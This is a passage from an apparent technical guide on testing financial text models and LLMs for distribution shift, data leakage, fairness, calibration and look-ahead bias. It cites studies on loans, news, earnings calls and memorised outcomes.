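The bank makes unprofitable loans in the flooded half and turns away good borrowers in the dry half, even though its average prediction is about right. The same can happen between industries. Of the four weather risks that Wu and colleagues tested on Chinese farm businesses, waterlogging from rain had the most influence on predicted default, and it presumably matters much less to a software company. A bank can correct its predictions separately for each region or industry, but it needs enough defaults in each to estimate a default rate.

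How much the text helps may also depend on the type of loan. In the Lending Club data, default rates ranged from 9.6% for car loans to 26.4% for small-business loans. Adding the BERT score improved balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of defaulters and non-defaulters classified correctly) by 9.2% for educational loans and 2.1% for loans labelled "other". But there were only 265 educational loans, of which about 45 defaulted, so the 9.2% figure is not very reliable.

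A more direct concern is that the model may be unfair to borrowers who write differently. The descriptions that BERT rated riskiest were often full of spelling and grammar mistakes, yet only one of the five riskiest-rated borrowers defaulted. This is weak evidence of unfairness, because those five scores, corrected for the training weights, correspond to risks of roughly 43% to 52%, so only about two defaults would be expected. The risk comes from applying the model to new groups. Mistakes may be a sign of carelessness among native speakers, but careful people writing in a second language can make them too.

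Prompted LLMs can also react to writing style. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, varying one attribute at a time. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, approved applications 3.5 percentage points more often when their English was more proficient. The researchers looked specifically for influences that models rarely cited as reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where it changed the decision, so a bank reading the model's explanations would miss most such cases.

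A larger study of financial complaints found smaller differences between groups. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had two LLMs rewrite 1,000 real complaints in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social status. Three AI systems then decided what remedy each customer should get. Complaints written in styles associated with older, college-educated or higher-status people did slightly better, but no gap in the rate of monetary remedies exceeded half a percentage point. The systems responded at least 49 times more strongly to relevant facts than to style.

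Individual decisions were less steady, with two versions of the same complaint leading to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Some rewrites may have changed the facts, since two other LLMs flagged important changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of those they checked, but decisions still varied among the rewrites that neither flagged. If the same is true of loan decisions, a lender that compares only approval rates between groups could conclude that style hardly matters, even though wording changes the outcome for some applicants.

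Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision. This cut the education gap by 94% and the social-status gap by 87% for GPT-4o-mini, but it reversed two gaps for another system and didn't make individual decisions more stable. A bank that wants to treat borrowers more equally by standardising their text would have to test the effect on its own model.

Names can have a much larger effect than style. *MortarBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that process mortgage applications, inserted payments from various names into applicants' bank statements. The agents classified payments from non-English names as foreign 74.0% of the time. The rate was 46.4% for Spanish and French names and 92.4% for names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script, but it fell to 52.9% when the names in those scripts were written in the Latin alphabet. A name doesn't show which country a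 payment came from, so this kind of mistake could lead to extra questions or delays for applicants whose relatives or employers have such names. If a bank has had few such customers, the mistakes would barely affect its average test scores and might become obvious only after the bank began lending in a more diverse area.

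## Tests that reveal the loss

Developers usually test a text model on labelled texts held out of training. Many choose these texts at random, so the training and test texts come from the same months, companies and events. A high score is then little evidence that the model will work under distribution shift. In a direct comparison on financial news, one model looked three times as good with a random split as with a chronological one. Better tests hold out whole periods, companies or industries. Even then, a score may fall only because the new texts are hard for any model, and checking this requires a second model.

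### Why a random split hides the loss

Suppose three websites report the same takeover, and a developer puts each article in the training set with a probability of 80%. If one of the articles lands in the test set, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set. All three have the same label, which records whether the share price rose or fell the next day. The model can therefore get the test article right by having memorized a near-copy, which is impossible in live use because no copy with a known outcome exists yet.

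Overlap in companies and periods causes a weaker version of the same problem. A model that has learnt to link Tesla's name with gains, as in the earlier example, will be tested on other texts about Tesla from the same months, when the link still holds.

*Spend Classification Without Leakage* (Gupta, 2026) measured the effect in a neighbouring field, where models assign product codes to short descriptions of purchases by two US state governments. Organisations often buy the same things again, so with a random split about 61% of the test descriptions also appeared in the training data. On Californian orders, a simple classifier chose the right code for 56.0% of the repeated descriptions but only 31.9% of the new ones. When a commercial system went into use at three organisations, reviewers accepted 32.4% of its suggestions for new descriptions, close to the lower figure. News articles probably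 contain fewer exact repeats than purchase orders, but many more paraphrases.

### The same news, split two ways

*Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP* (Xue, Guesmi and colleagues, 2026) compared random and chronological train-test splits of 49,799 news articles, mostly from 2025, about companies on 64 stock exchanges. The models predicted whether a company's share price would rise or fall over the next trading day. In the chronological split, the training articles ended in March 2025 and the test articles ran from June to August. The random splits had training and test sets the same sizes as those in the chronological split.

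The table shows Matthews correlation coefficients (MCC), which run from −1 to 1. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and an MCC of 0.10 means about 55% accuracy when rises and falls are equally common. MiniLM is a small general-purpose model that turns sentences into vectors. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees.

| Model | Random split | Chronological split |
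|---|---|---|
| Word counts, logistic regression | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| FinBERT vectors, logistic regression | 0.068 | 0.060 |
| FinBERT vectors, random forest | 0.154 | 0.051 |
| MiniLM vectors, random forest | 0.178 | 0.033 |
| Word counts and non-text data, random forest | 0.157 | 0.032 |
| FinBERT, fine-tuned | 0.112 | 0.064 |

A developer who relied on the random split would choose the random forest with MiniLM vectors, but logistic regression with FinBERT vectors scored almost twice as high on later articles. The random forests gained most from the random split, probably because they are flexible enough to memorise individual companies and events. Gupta found a similar problem on one of the two sets of purchases. The random split showed no difference between a fine-tuned transformer and a method that copies the code of the most similar training description, but the transformer scored 2.3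 to 3.6 points higher on three stricter splits.

Xue and colleagues also report the random score divided by the chronological one, which reached 6.5 for one model. This ratio can be misleading when the chronological score is near zero. On a second collection of news, a random forest had a ratio of 28.9 only because its chronological score was 0.001; its random score was just 0.029. The researchers recommend looking at the difference between the two scores instead.

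The paper calls the whole difference leakage, which seems too strong. A model trained on a random sample has also seen other articles from the test months, so real changes in the news reduce its accuracy less. The random and chronological splits also use different test articles. Since the chronological training data ended only two months before the test, I'd guess that near-copies and memorised companies account for much of the gap, but the design can't show how much.

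### Holding out periods, companies and industries

In an out-of-time test, the developer trains the model on texts from before a cutoff date and tests it once on later texts. The developer should choose between versions of the model using a separate validation set from before the test period, because the best score among many versions is partly luck. Xue and colleagues tried 360 settings for a model of merger and acquisition news. The best setting on the validation articles had a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.228 there and 0.138 on the test articles.

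Testing a model with a single cutoff date takes little work, but the result depends on what happened after that date. If the following year was calm, the bank still doesn't know how its model would do in a recession.

A rolling test repeats the procedure over successive periods. The developer trains on data up to the end of 2018 and tests on 2019, then trains on data up to the end of 2019 and tests on 2020, and so on. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (2026) recommends letting the training set grow and reporting the score for every period, since the early models have less data and lower the average. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) describes a way to control for the amount of data: shuffle the rows and repeat the test with training sets of the same sizes. Any difference between the original and shuffled results then comes from the order of events.

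At each step, the model should learn only from labels that somebody could have known at the time. Zavitsanos, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2021), in *Financial misstatement detection*, looked for annual reports with errors in their accounts. These errors often take years to come to light, and almost 40% of the faulty reports in the training data had not been exposed by the test year. When the researchers labelled those reports as clean, as a developer at the time would have done, the text model's scores dropped sharply.

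A held-out-company test puts all of a company's documents in either the training set or the test set. The developer needs a permanent identifier for each company, because different companies can use the same ticker symbol at different times. Zavitsanos and colleagues found that a model given only company names did almost as well as one given the text of the reports, so if a company's documents appear in both sets, a test can mostly measure whether the model recognises repeat offenders.

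This test suits a lender that expects new customers. A fund that trades the same 500 shares every year can legitimately use what its model has learnt about those companies, so it may do better to report results for familiar and new companies separately. On the merger news, Xue and colleagues' model had an MCC of 0.043 for companies with no training articles and 0.143 for those with one or two. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the model did worst, at −0.121, on the few articles about companies with ten or more training articles.

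A held-out-industry test trains a model without one industry, then tests it on that industry. The developer should also leave that industry out of the validation set, and should repeat the test for each industry because results differ a lot between them. *CR-COPEC* (2023) tested models that find sentences explaining why a company's results changed. Models trained on the finance sector transferred worst to other sectors, yet training on other sectors helped with finance. So even if a bank's model trained on manufacturers works on retailers, the bank can't assume that a model trained on retailers will work on manufacturers.

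Sometimes both the industry and the period are new. A bank that plans to start lending to shipping companies next year can train a model on non-shipping loans up to mid-2021 and test it on shipping loans from 2023. Stein's *Benchmarking default prediction models* describes a similar way to validate default models that allows for changes in both the period and the mix of companies. Testing a new period, a new industry and both together separately is useful because the loss when both change may be larger than the sum of the other two losses.

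The combined test leaves very little data. If the bank has 300 shipping loans and 2% default, its test contains six defaults. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) requires at least 20 positive cases in the training data and five each in the validation and test sets, though even five is too few for a precise score.

### Leaving a gap before the test

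A chronological split can still leak information from the test period into training if outcomes take time. Suppose a bank counts defaults within 18 months, trains on loans made up to December 2022 and tests on loans from January 2023. The outcomes of the last training loans run until June 2024, so the training data include defaults from well inside the test period. If a large employer closed in 2023, the closure may have caused defaults in both sets. Using only training loans made before mid-2021 would prevent this leak, because every training outcome would be complete before the first test loan.

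For a fund that forecasts returns over 20 trading days, articles published on consecutive days have outcomes that share 19 of those 20 days. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* recommends a gap of

H + cτ

where H is the length of the outcome window, τ measures how long the data stay correlated with their own past, and c is about 2 or 3. If volatility takes 15 days to lose half its correlation, the gap should be 50 to 65 days. The paper rules out shuffled splits completely when outcomes overlap.

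The gap between data splits has to be longer when inputs include data from earlier days. In *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*, some inputs summarise the previous 60 trading days and the forecasts extend up to 20 days ahead. The paper leaves 140 trading days between training and validation, and another 140 between validation and test.

A gap between training and test also makes the training data older. A gap as long as the outcome window is realistic, because a bank has to wait 18 months for its labels. A longer gap makes the test somewhat harsher than live use. Zavitsanos and colleagues found that leaving two years between training and test lowered scores further, even though it removed many of the reports with errors nobody had found yet.

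### A harder test set or a failed transfer

A model's score can fall on new data even if it has carried over everything useful it learnt. To separate the two causes, a developer needs a second model trained on the new data. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, set out the arithmetic. Let S(A → B) be the score of a model trained on data A and tested on data B. Then

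transfer loss = S(B → B) − S(A → B)

This is the subtraction used earlier for errors between industries, turned round because higher scores are better. The drop that a bank would normally notice is different:

visible drop = S(A → A) − S(A → B) = transfer loss + [S(A → A) − S(B → B)]

The part in square brackets measures how much harder B is than A for a model trained on the right data. The invented AUROC scores below show how misleading the visible drop can be.

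| Invented AUROC scores | Tested on 2019 | Tested on 2020 | Tested on 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 2019 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Trained on 2020 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Trained on 2021 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

The 2019 model's score falls from 0.74 to 0.63 in 2020, a visible drop of 0.11. But a model trained on 2020 data scores only 0.65, so the transfer loss is 0.02. The other 0.09 arises because defaults in 2020 were hard to predict from text. In 2021 the 2019 model scores 0.70, a visible drop of 0.04 from 0.74. A model trained on 2021 data scores 0.76, so the transfer loss is 0.06, three times the 2020 loss.

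The bank should respond differently in each case. In 2020 newer training texts would hardly have helped, so the bank would need other data or stricter lending limits. In 2021 it had much more to gain from new training texts, but in January it could not yet have trained on that year's outcomes. The bank can therefore use the transfer loss to explain a fall in the score afterwards, but not to work out what score it could have had at the time.

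As with industries, both models need the same test texts and similar amounts of training data. *Mind the Gap* (2021) compared language models trained on older text with control models, testing both on the same period. *Volatility Prediction using Financial Disclosures Sentiments with Word Embedding-based IR Models* (2017) shows why the amount of data matters. Models trained only on one sector's annual reports did no better than a general model trained on all of them, apparently because they had fewer reports to learn from. Their results differed greatly from those of mixed-sector models trained on equally few reports.

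The scores on the table's diagonal also need a clean split between training and test texts. If the developer divides the 2021 texts at random, near-copies will end up in both sets, which will raise S(B → B) and make the transfer loss look too big. The monthly drops that Guo and colleagues found on StockTwits may have this problem. They are visible drops, so they also include differences in difficulty between months, but those should largely cancel out in the average.

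If it isn't practical to train a comparable model for every period, a developer can at least compare each model's score with the average score of all models on the same test year. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023) does this to remove differences in difficulty between years.

Calderon and colleagues tested 21 models on more than 14,000 shifts between kinds of text, none of them financial. For fine-tuned models, differences in how difficult the texts were explained 27% to 96% of the variation in visible drops, depending on the task, but only 2% to 60% of the variation in transfer losses. Many published drops may therefore overstate how badly models transfer. In other cases, easier new texts raised models' scores even though the models were less accurate on those texts than they could have been.

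In a financial example, Xue and colleagues' merger model had an MCC of 0.138 on the 2025 test articles and −0.016 on American merger news from 2009 to 2020. A model of the same type trained on the American news scored −0.011 on it, so the transfer loss was only 0.005. The researchers conclude that the signal belongs to a particular market and period. That may be right, but this kind of model did no better than chance on the American articles even when trained on them, so the merger model's low score there isn't evidence of a failure to transfer.

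### What an average score leaves out

An average over industries or periods can hide a large loss in one of them. When Calderon and colleagues moved a large RoBERTa model between types of customer review, it lost an average of 3.0 F1 points, but the worst transfer loss was 19.8. A bank should report the result for the worst group and the number of defaults in that group, because the worst of many small groups will look bad by chance. If a model had the same true AUROC in eleven industries, and each estimate had a standard error of 0.05, the lowest estimate would typically be about 0.08 below the average.

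One group of cases can also make a weak model look good. Efe, Sapra and Ahmed (2026) tested whether earnings calls give early warning that a company will have to correct its published accounts in *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* They compared 109 calls before such corrections with 218 calls from other companies in the same quarter, and never used the same company for both training and testing. The text model's AUROC was 0.628, but it fell to 0.562, no longer clearly better than chance, without the cases linked to special-purpose acquisition companies (shells that raise money on the stock market to buy a private business). Many of those cases came in 2021, around the time of a regulator's statement on one accounting question, so a lender can't count on seeing the same pattern again.

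A separate score for the rarer outcome is just as important. In Guo and colleagues' test, a logistic regression trained on a single month of posts lost 1.1 F1 points on bullish posts in the next month and 10.0 on bearish ones. The average loss, 5.6 points, is far from both figures. Lenders care most about the rare class because it contains the defaults.

Good rankings don't guarantee good probabilities either. The merger model's Brier score was 0.256. Shares rose after 59.4% of the test articles, so a forecaster who always said 59% would have had a better (lower) score of 0.241. A fund shouldn't use the model's probabilities to size its bets.

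Calibration is especially hard to test in lending because borrowers default together. If 1,000 borrowers each have a 2% risk and default independently, a bank would rarely see more than 29 defaults. In a mild downturn it might see 35, even if 2% is right on average over many years. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005) warns that tests assuming independence can reject well-calibrated models. Tests that allow for correlation catch only fairly obvious errors. Several years of results are much more useful here than several thousand extra loans from one year.

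Repeated companies and dates cause the same difficulty for every other score. If each company contributes m texts, and the model's errors on one company's texts have a correlation of ρ, then n texts are worth only about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 1,000 articles about 50 companies and a correlation of 0.2, that is 208, and the true confidence interval is more than twice as wide as the usual formula suggests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a standard error that allows for such clusters, and Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, do the same for a range of classification scores.

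A simpler method is to repeatedly draw whole companies or whole weeks at random, with replacement, and recalculate the score each time. Xue and colleagues did this with weeks and got a 95% interval of 0.066 to 0.205 for the merger model, though with only 11 weeks the interval is uncertain. A developer whose data has both repeated companies and busy dates could calculate the interval each way and report the wider one.

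Finally, every text model needs to be compared with a baseline that uses no text. For earnings calls, Yu and colleagues used the average of a company's past volatility. Efe and colleagues used public facts such as company size, losses, late filings and changes of auditor. Their baseline had an AUROC of 0.651, slightly above the text model's 0.628, and adding the text to it made no difference. When they trained on cases up to 2019 and tested on later ones, the baseline scored 0.594 and the text model 0.572.

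The text may still contain something useful. The 95% interval for the gain in the main test ran from −0.06 to 0.06, and widened to −0.05 to 0.11 when the researchers also refitted the models on each resample. The wider interval is more realistic because a different sample of companies would have produced a different model as well as a different test. A gain of 0.11 would matter to a lender, so 109 cases are too few to tell whether the text helps.

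### Twelve models and two rankings

Many developers choose a sentiment model by its score on the Financial PhraseBank, a set of labelled news sentences. To test whether this score is a good guide, Bisharat and Hean ran twelve models on 2,264 sentences on which all annotators had agreed, and then on 221 quarterly earnings releases from 15 large American companies between 2022 and mid-2026.

| Model | Type | Accuracy (%) | F1 on negative sentences |
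|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large-Financial | Fine-tuned classifier | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| DistilRoBERTa-Financial | Fine-tuned classifier | 99.7 | 99.2 |
| FinancialBERT | Fine-tuned classifier | 98.9 | 98.5 |
| FinBERT | Fine-tuned classifier | 97.2 | 94.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 | LLM | 92.1 | 91.5 |
| FinBERT-Tone | Fine-tuned classifier | 91.7 | 90.6 |
| Mistral | LLM | 88.7 | 92.4 |
| Llama 3.2 | LLM | 82.3 | 82.8 |
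| Gemma 3 | LLM | 73.0 | 76.0 |
| Loughran–McDonald | Word list | 64.3 | 32.1 |
| VADER | Word list | 57.1 | 27.8 |
| TextBlob | Word list | 54.3 | 39.1 |

The top two models had already trained on the PhraseBank, so their near-perfect scores partly measure memorization. The test also used only sentences whose labels all annotators agreed on, which makes it easier than reading a real earnings release, where good and bad news often appear together.

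The benchmark ranking did not carry over to the market. None of the twelve models' scores had a statistically significant correlation with the next day's share return, so the models cannot be meaningfully ranked on that measure. Nor did the scores of Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers added as a more powerful comparison. For earnings surprises, meaning how far earnings beat or missed analysts' forecasts, the rankings agreed loosely at best. Several fine-tuned classifiers had significant correlations, but the strongest belonged to FinancialBERT, which came third on the benchmark. Among the LLMs, Bisharat and Hean single out Mistral and Llama 3.2 for their positive correlations, though Qwen 2.5 was more accurate than either.

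The result for returns is weaker than it seems. With 221 independent releases, a correlation would need to exceed about 0.13 to be significant. But the 15 companies appear about 15 times each. If the errors within each company had a correlation of 0.2, the sample would be equivalent to only 59 independent releases, and the threshold would rise to about 0.26. Funds that trade often enough can make money from much smaller correlations. The researchers also measured returns from the close on the announcement day. Companies such as JPMorgan Chase and Coca-Cola usually report before the market opens, so this measure misses the first reaction to their releases.

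The link with earnings surprises has little direct value for a trader, because the release already states the earnings. But the link suggests that the better models pick up real information about the company, mostly when results are far above or below expectations.

A benchmark like this can rule out tools that misread plain sentences, such as word lists with an F1 near 30 on bad news, but it doesn't show which model is best among those that score above 90%. A fund should choose among them with a rolling test on the returns it hopes to predict. A lender has even less reason to rely on the benchmark, since Bisharat and Hean did not test any of the models on defaults.

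## Language models that have already seen the outcome

Suppose a fund trains a classifier on headlines up to 2018 and tests it on headlines from 2020. The test is out-of-time for everything the fund did itself. But if the classifier is built on a language model whose training text runs to 2023, that text probably includes articles about what happened to the same companies in 2020. The test score may then suffer from look-ahead bias, which the fund cannot remove by splitting its headlines differently. With a prompted LLM, the fund may not train anything, so the date that matters is the model's training cutoff. GPT-3.5's steady scores on StockTwits posts were hard to interpret for this reason.

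On 28 July 2020 Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by about 318% the next day. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama 3.3, a Meta model with a training cutoff of December 2023, only the company's name, its ticker and the date 29 July 2020, and asked whether the share price went up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of 0.9999. If it had also been shown the loan headline, a correct forecast would therefore have been no evidence that it could judge the news.

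### COVID-19 in forecasts from 2019

It is usually hard to prove that a good forecast came from later information. Let Y be the outcome and X the text. Then

Y = μ(X) + ε

where μ(X) is the best forecast anyone could have made at the time and ε is the part that nobody could have predicted. A forecast has look-ahead bias if it is correlated with ε. But nobody observes μ(X), so an accurate forecast may just reflect skill.

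Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, tested for lookahead bias by checking whether a model's predictions used a word that did not exist yet. They gave Llama 2 the openings of 1,000 earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked it to predict each company's risks in 2020. The prompt gave the date of the call and told the model to consider only information available by then, but 6.8% of the answers still mentioned "COVID-19". Without that instruction, 12.2% did.

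Leaks that no single word reveals would be harder for a bank or fund to notice. When the researchers gave the model calls from late 2018 and asked about 2019, 19.7% of the answers mentioned a pandemic, a disease outbreak or supply chains. The figure was 26.6% for the 2019 calls. Some of that rise could be legitimate, since companies had other reasons to worry about supply chains in late 2019, such as tariffs. But a credit model that used these lists of risks would appear to have predicted the problems of 2020.

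Knowing what happened later can affect how a model reads a text, even if the model never saw that text in training. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, give the example of a 2007 article about housing, which a model trained only on text up to 2007 might call optimistic and one trained on text covering the 2008 crash might call negative. They suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. That knowledge wouldn't change a revenue figure copied from a report, but it could change a judgment of sentiment or a list of risks.

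Lenders' loan files are private, so a public LLM is unlikely to have memorised whether a particular small business repaid, but its training data may well include which industries suffered in 2020. When Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT list reasons for default in loan notes from 2008 and 2009, its answers could have reflected what people wrote about the financial crisis afterwards. Lenders to large listed companies also face the risk that the model has memorised the outcomes themselves, because newspapers report those companies' bankruptcies.

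### Knowing the outcome and knowing the company

Information about a company in a model's training data can also make its forecasts worse. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023) gives the example of a neutral headline saying that Google will announce its third-quarter 2019 results the next day. A model that has memorised the poor results might classify the headline as bad news, which would be look-ahead bias. A model that has learned only that Google generally did well in 2019 might classify it as good news, an error that Glasserman and Lin call a distraction effect.

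They tested GPT-3.5 on two collections of headlines from 2015 to 2022, one with 129,431 headlines about 6,723 companies and the other with 181,908 headlines about 678 large companies. They made a second version of each headline by replacing the company's name and its best-known products with "Blahblahblah". With each version, they simulated buying shares after good news and selling short after bad news.

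Before GPT-3.5's cutoff in September 2021, trading on the anonymous headlines earned more than trading on the originals. Memorised outcomes can only raise simulated profits, so Glasserman and Lin conclude that distraction by what the model knew about the companies must have lowered profits by more. The difference was greatest for large companies, which GPT-3.5 presumably knew most about. After the cutoff, the difference was no longer statistically significant overall, although the evidence for larger companies was borderline.

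The test measures only the net effect of memorised outcomes and distraction. If memorised outcomes added 5 points to the return and distraction took away 7, the anonymous headlines would return 2 points more, just as they would if the effects were 1 and 3 points. The result therefore doesn't show that look-ahead bias was small. The period after the cutoff lasted only 15 months, so the loss of significance there is weak evidence that the distraction had gone.

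### Measuring recall separately from the forecast

Gao and colleagues measure what a model recalls and check whether its forecasts are better where it recalls more. Both the measure and the results changed between the first draft of their paper, in December 2025, and the June 2026 version.

For each headline, they first ask Llama 3.3 about the company's share price on the next trading day, without showing it the headline. The model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Instead of using only the answer, the researchers read off the probability of each word and calculate

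R = P(up) + P(down)

This recall score, R, is close to 1 if the model gives a direction and close to 0 if it answers "unknown". From 2012 to 2023, R was at least 0.95 for about 23% of the company-days and close to zero for about 42%. In 2024, after the training cutoff, all 7,806 scores were below 0.0001. This is strong evidence that R depends on what was in the training text.

A model can have a high recall score and still remember the direction wrongly, so the researchers also tested whether P(up) − P(down) predicted the actual return. For company-days in the upper half of recall scores, an increase of 1 in this difference was associated with a return 0.31 percentage points higher. In the lower half there was no clear relation. The recalled direction therefore contains some information, but not much. Daily returns in the data had a standard deviation of about 4.3%, so a model that always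 remembered the direction correctly would probably show an effect of 2 percentage points or more. The observed effect is much smaller, so many of the high scores must be confident guesses.

Next, the model reads the headline and labels it good (S = 1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. The researchers fit the regression

next-day return = aS + bR + c(S × R) + company and date effects + error

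If the labels draw on memorised outcomes, they should predict returns better where R is high, and c should be positive. Otherwise, R should make no difference to how well they predict returns, and c should be zero. Gao and colleagues repeat the procedure with the first 1,000 words of earnings calls, asking the model whether the company will raise or cut its capital spending. The outcome is capital spending two quarters later as a percentage of assets.

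| | Headlines and returns | Calls and capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Period before the cutoff | 2012–2023 | 2006–2020 |
| Observations | 91,357 | 106,994 |
| Effect of the model's forecast, in percentage points | 0.21 | 0.547 |
| Interaction with recall, c | 0.162 (t = 3.64) | 0.512 (t = 2.01) |
| Extra effect when R is one standard deviation higher | 32% | 12% |
| Effect of the forecast after the cutoff | 0.436 (t = 6.47) | 0.230 (t = 3.44) |

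For headlines, the label's effect was 0.141 points where R was zero and 0.303 where R was one. The average effect was 0.21, so roughly a third of it was associated with recall. For capital spending, the model's output rarely indicated any recall, and average R never exceeded about 0.05 in any year. Multiplying 0.05 by 0.512 gives 0.026, or about 5% of the average effect. The 12% in the table applies to a company-quarter with an unusually high score.

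Both kinds of forecast still worked after the cutoff, when the model could not have memorised the outcomes. The effect for headlines was twice as large as before. Memorisation can't explain this increase, so something else must have changed, perhaps the companies in the news or how quickly investors reacted. The fall in the effect for capital spending can't be attributed to look-ahead bias alone, because the researchers had too few quarters to control for each company and controlled for industry instead.

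Gao and colleagues also report that c was not significant after the cutoff, as they expected. This adds little, because recall scores in that period were so close to zero that the regression had almost no variation to estimate c from.

In *Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026), Jingyu He raises several problems with the method, based on the version from May 2026. The model tends to recall days that attracted a lot of attention, such as crisis days. If news moves prices more on such days, c could be positive even if the model has not memorised any outcomes. He suggests comparing companies and events that attracted similar attention, and repeating the test with recall scores from the wrong date. The headline might also trigger a memory that the name and date alone do not, in which case R would be too low.

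Jingyu He also shows that the test can miss a perfect leak, in which a model simply repeats the outcomes. Outcomes then rise by one unit for each unit in the forecast. The same is true, on average, of the best possible numerical forecasts from a model with no memory, so c is zero. The June version excludes this case by assumption. The problem is less of a concern for a fund that uses good-or-bad labels than for one that asks for forecasts in per cent, because a label that always matched the direction of the return would have a much larger effect than one produced without memory of the outcome.

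### Why instructions and masking fall short

Telling a model to ignore later events may not stop it from using them. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o, whose training text ended in October 2023, for the S&P 500's closing value on past days. Its average error was 0.61% for days before the cutoff and 16.9% for days after it. When they told it to use only knowledge available up to the previous day, the error for days before the cutoff rose only to 0.81%. No forecaster without access to later data could be that accurate from the date alone.

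They also told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked, for each quarter, whether US economic growth exceeded 2.5%. When this limit was only in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the model was right for 98.0% of the quarters from 2011 onwards. When they repeated the limit in the question, the model refused to answer for 38 of 51 quarters and was right for only 69% of the rest.

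Even so, a fund could not use the second result as a fair test of forecasting. The model may have made its forecasts without using the outcomes in its training data, or it may only have produced text that resembles an uninformed forecaster's. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that outputs alone can't distinguish these cases, even if a developer has trained the model to forget. Poor forecasts are no more informative than good ones, because a model can produce them even when it has retained the outcomes.

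Masking removes names, dates and other details that might remind the model of the outcome, but it often fails on long texts. GPT-4o identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from one masked earnings call, which still mentioned delayed shipments, a retail division and a change in the tax laws. Across masked opening statements from 2006 to 2023, the model named the right company for 66% of large companies' calls and 31% of small companies'. Sarkar and Vafa got similar results from GPT-4, which identified 70% of companies when they removed the name and 61% when they also removed the products.

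A model that recognises a company also needs the date to know what happened next. GPT-4o identified the correct quarter and year for 93% of Apple's masked calls, but for only 2% of Meta's and 1% of Microsoft's. It also recognised companies from batches of masked headlines published after its cutoff, when it could not have known the outcomes. Masking may therefore reduce look-ahead bias even where the model can still name the company. But nobody can show that masking has removed all of the bias, because a model that fails to name the company may still recognise the industry or the state of the economy.

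Single headlines are easier to mask than earnings calls. For the largest tenth of companies, GPT-4o identified the company behind a masked headline 7.5% of the time, hardly better than the 7.0% it would have got by always naming the company with the most headlines. This makes Glasserman and Lin's method more credible for headlines than it would be for earnings calls.

Masking also removes information that a forecaster needs. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that "a company reported weak demand" gives a forecaster very little information, while a report of weak Chinese demand from a smartphone maker in late 2018 effectively identifies Apple. Removing the industry and the year would also hide from a lender much of what determines whether a borrower can repay.

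Pipelines that use a model's vectors instead of its answers may have the same problem, but the evidence is weaker. Lopez-Lira and colleagues turned unfinished sentences about US economic data into vectors and fitted a ridge regression to the previous five years of data. Its predictions correlated at 0.93 with actual unemployment, compared with 0.39 for a five-year average. Yet the vectors worked almost as well when the sentences contained only a date. If neighbouring dates have similar vectors, the regression may only be repeating recent unemployment, which changes slowly, so a comparison with the previous month's figure would have been a harder test.

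### Models that stop at a known date

Point-in-time models such as ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT are trained only on text from before a cutoff date, so their training data doesn't include later outcomes. To simulate trading in 2015, a researcher can use the version trained on text up to the end of 2014, then move to the next version for 2016.

A model that follows instructions needs a second stage of training on example questions and answers, which can also contain information from after the model's cutoff. For ChronoGPT-Instruct, the researchers used GPT-4.1 to check every example and kept only those it classified with full confidence as text that could have been written before 2000. They then asked each version of the model to complete a list of US presidents, and none correctly named a president elected after its cutoff, according to *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*.

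Other researchers have trained larger models. Yan and Tang's *DatedGPT* describes twelve models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and was trained on 100 billion tokens of text. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* describes models with up to 4 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, with a version for each month from 2013 to 2024. On general language tests, these models came close to conventional models of similar size but trailed them on several tasks.

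Excluding later text doesn't guarantee that a model is free of later information. Publication dates can be wrong, especially for printed material digitised later. Sarkar and Vafa describe how the choice of which texts to include can also leak information. Suppose a developer collects old news only about companies that still exist today. Small companies that had a bad quarter and closed would be missing, so the model would rate small companies too favourably, even if every article predated the cutoff. This would be a serious error for a lender, because the missing companies are the ones that defaulted.

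Model size is a bigger practical limitation. A bank can't buy a version of a leading 2026 model trained only on data up to 2015, so a test over many years has to use a much weaker model. If the weaker model fails, the stronger one might still have succeeded. If the weaker model succeeds, the bank has good evidence that the text contained usable information at the time, but not that its chosen LLM would have used it equally well.

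### Why estimates of the bias differ

Some studies find that look-ahead bias makes little difference to trading results, while others find a very large effect.

| Study | Model | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He, Lv and colleagues | ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT | Turn headlines into vectors for a regression | Similar performance whether training text ended in 1999 or later |
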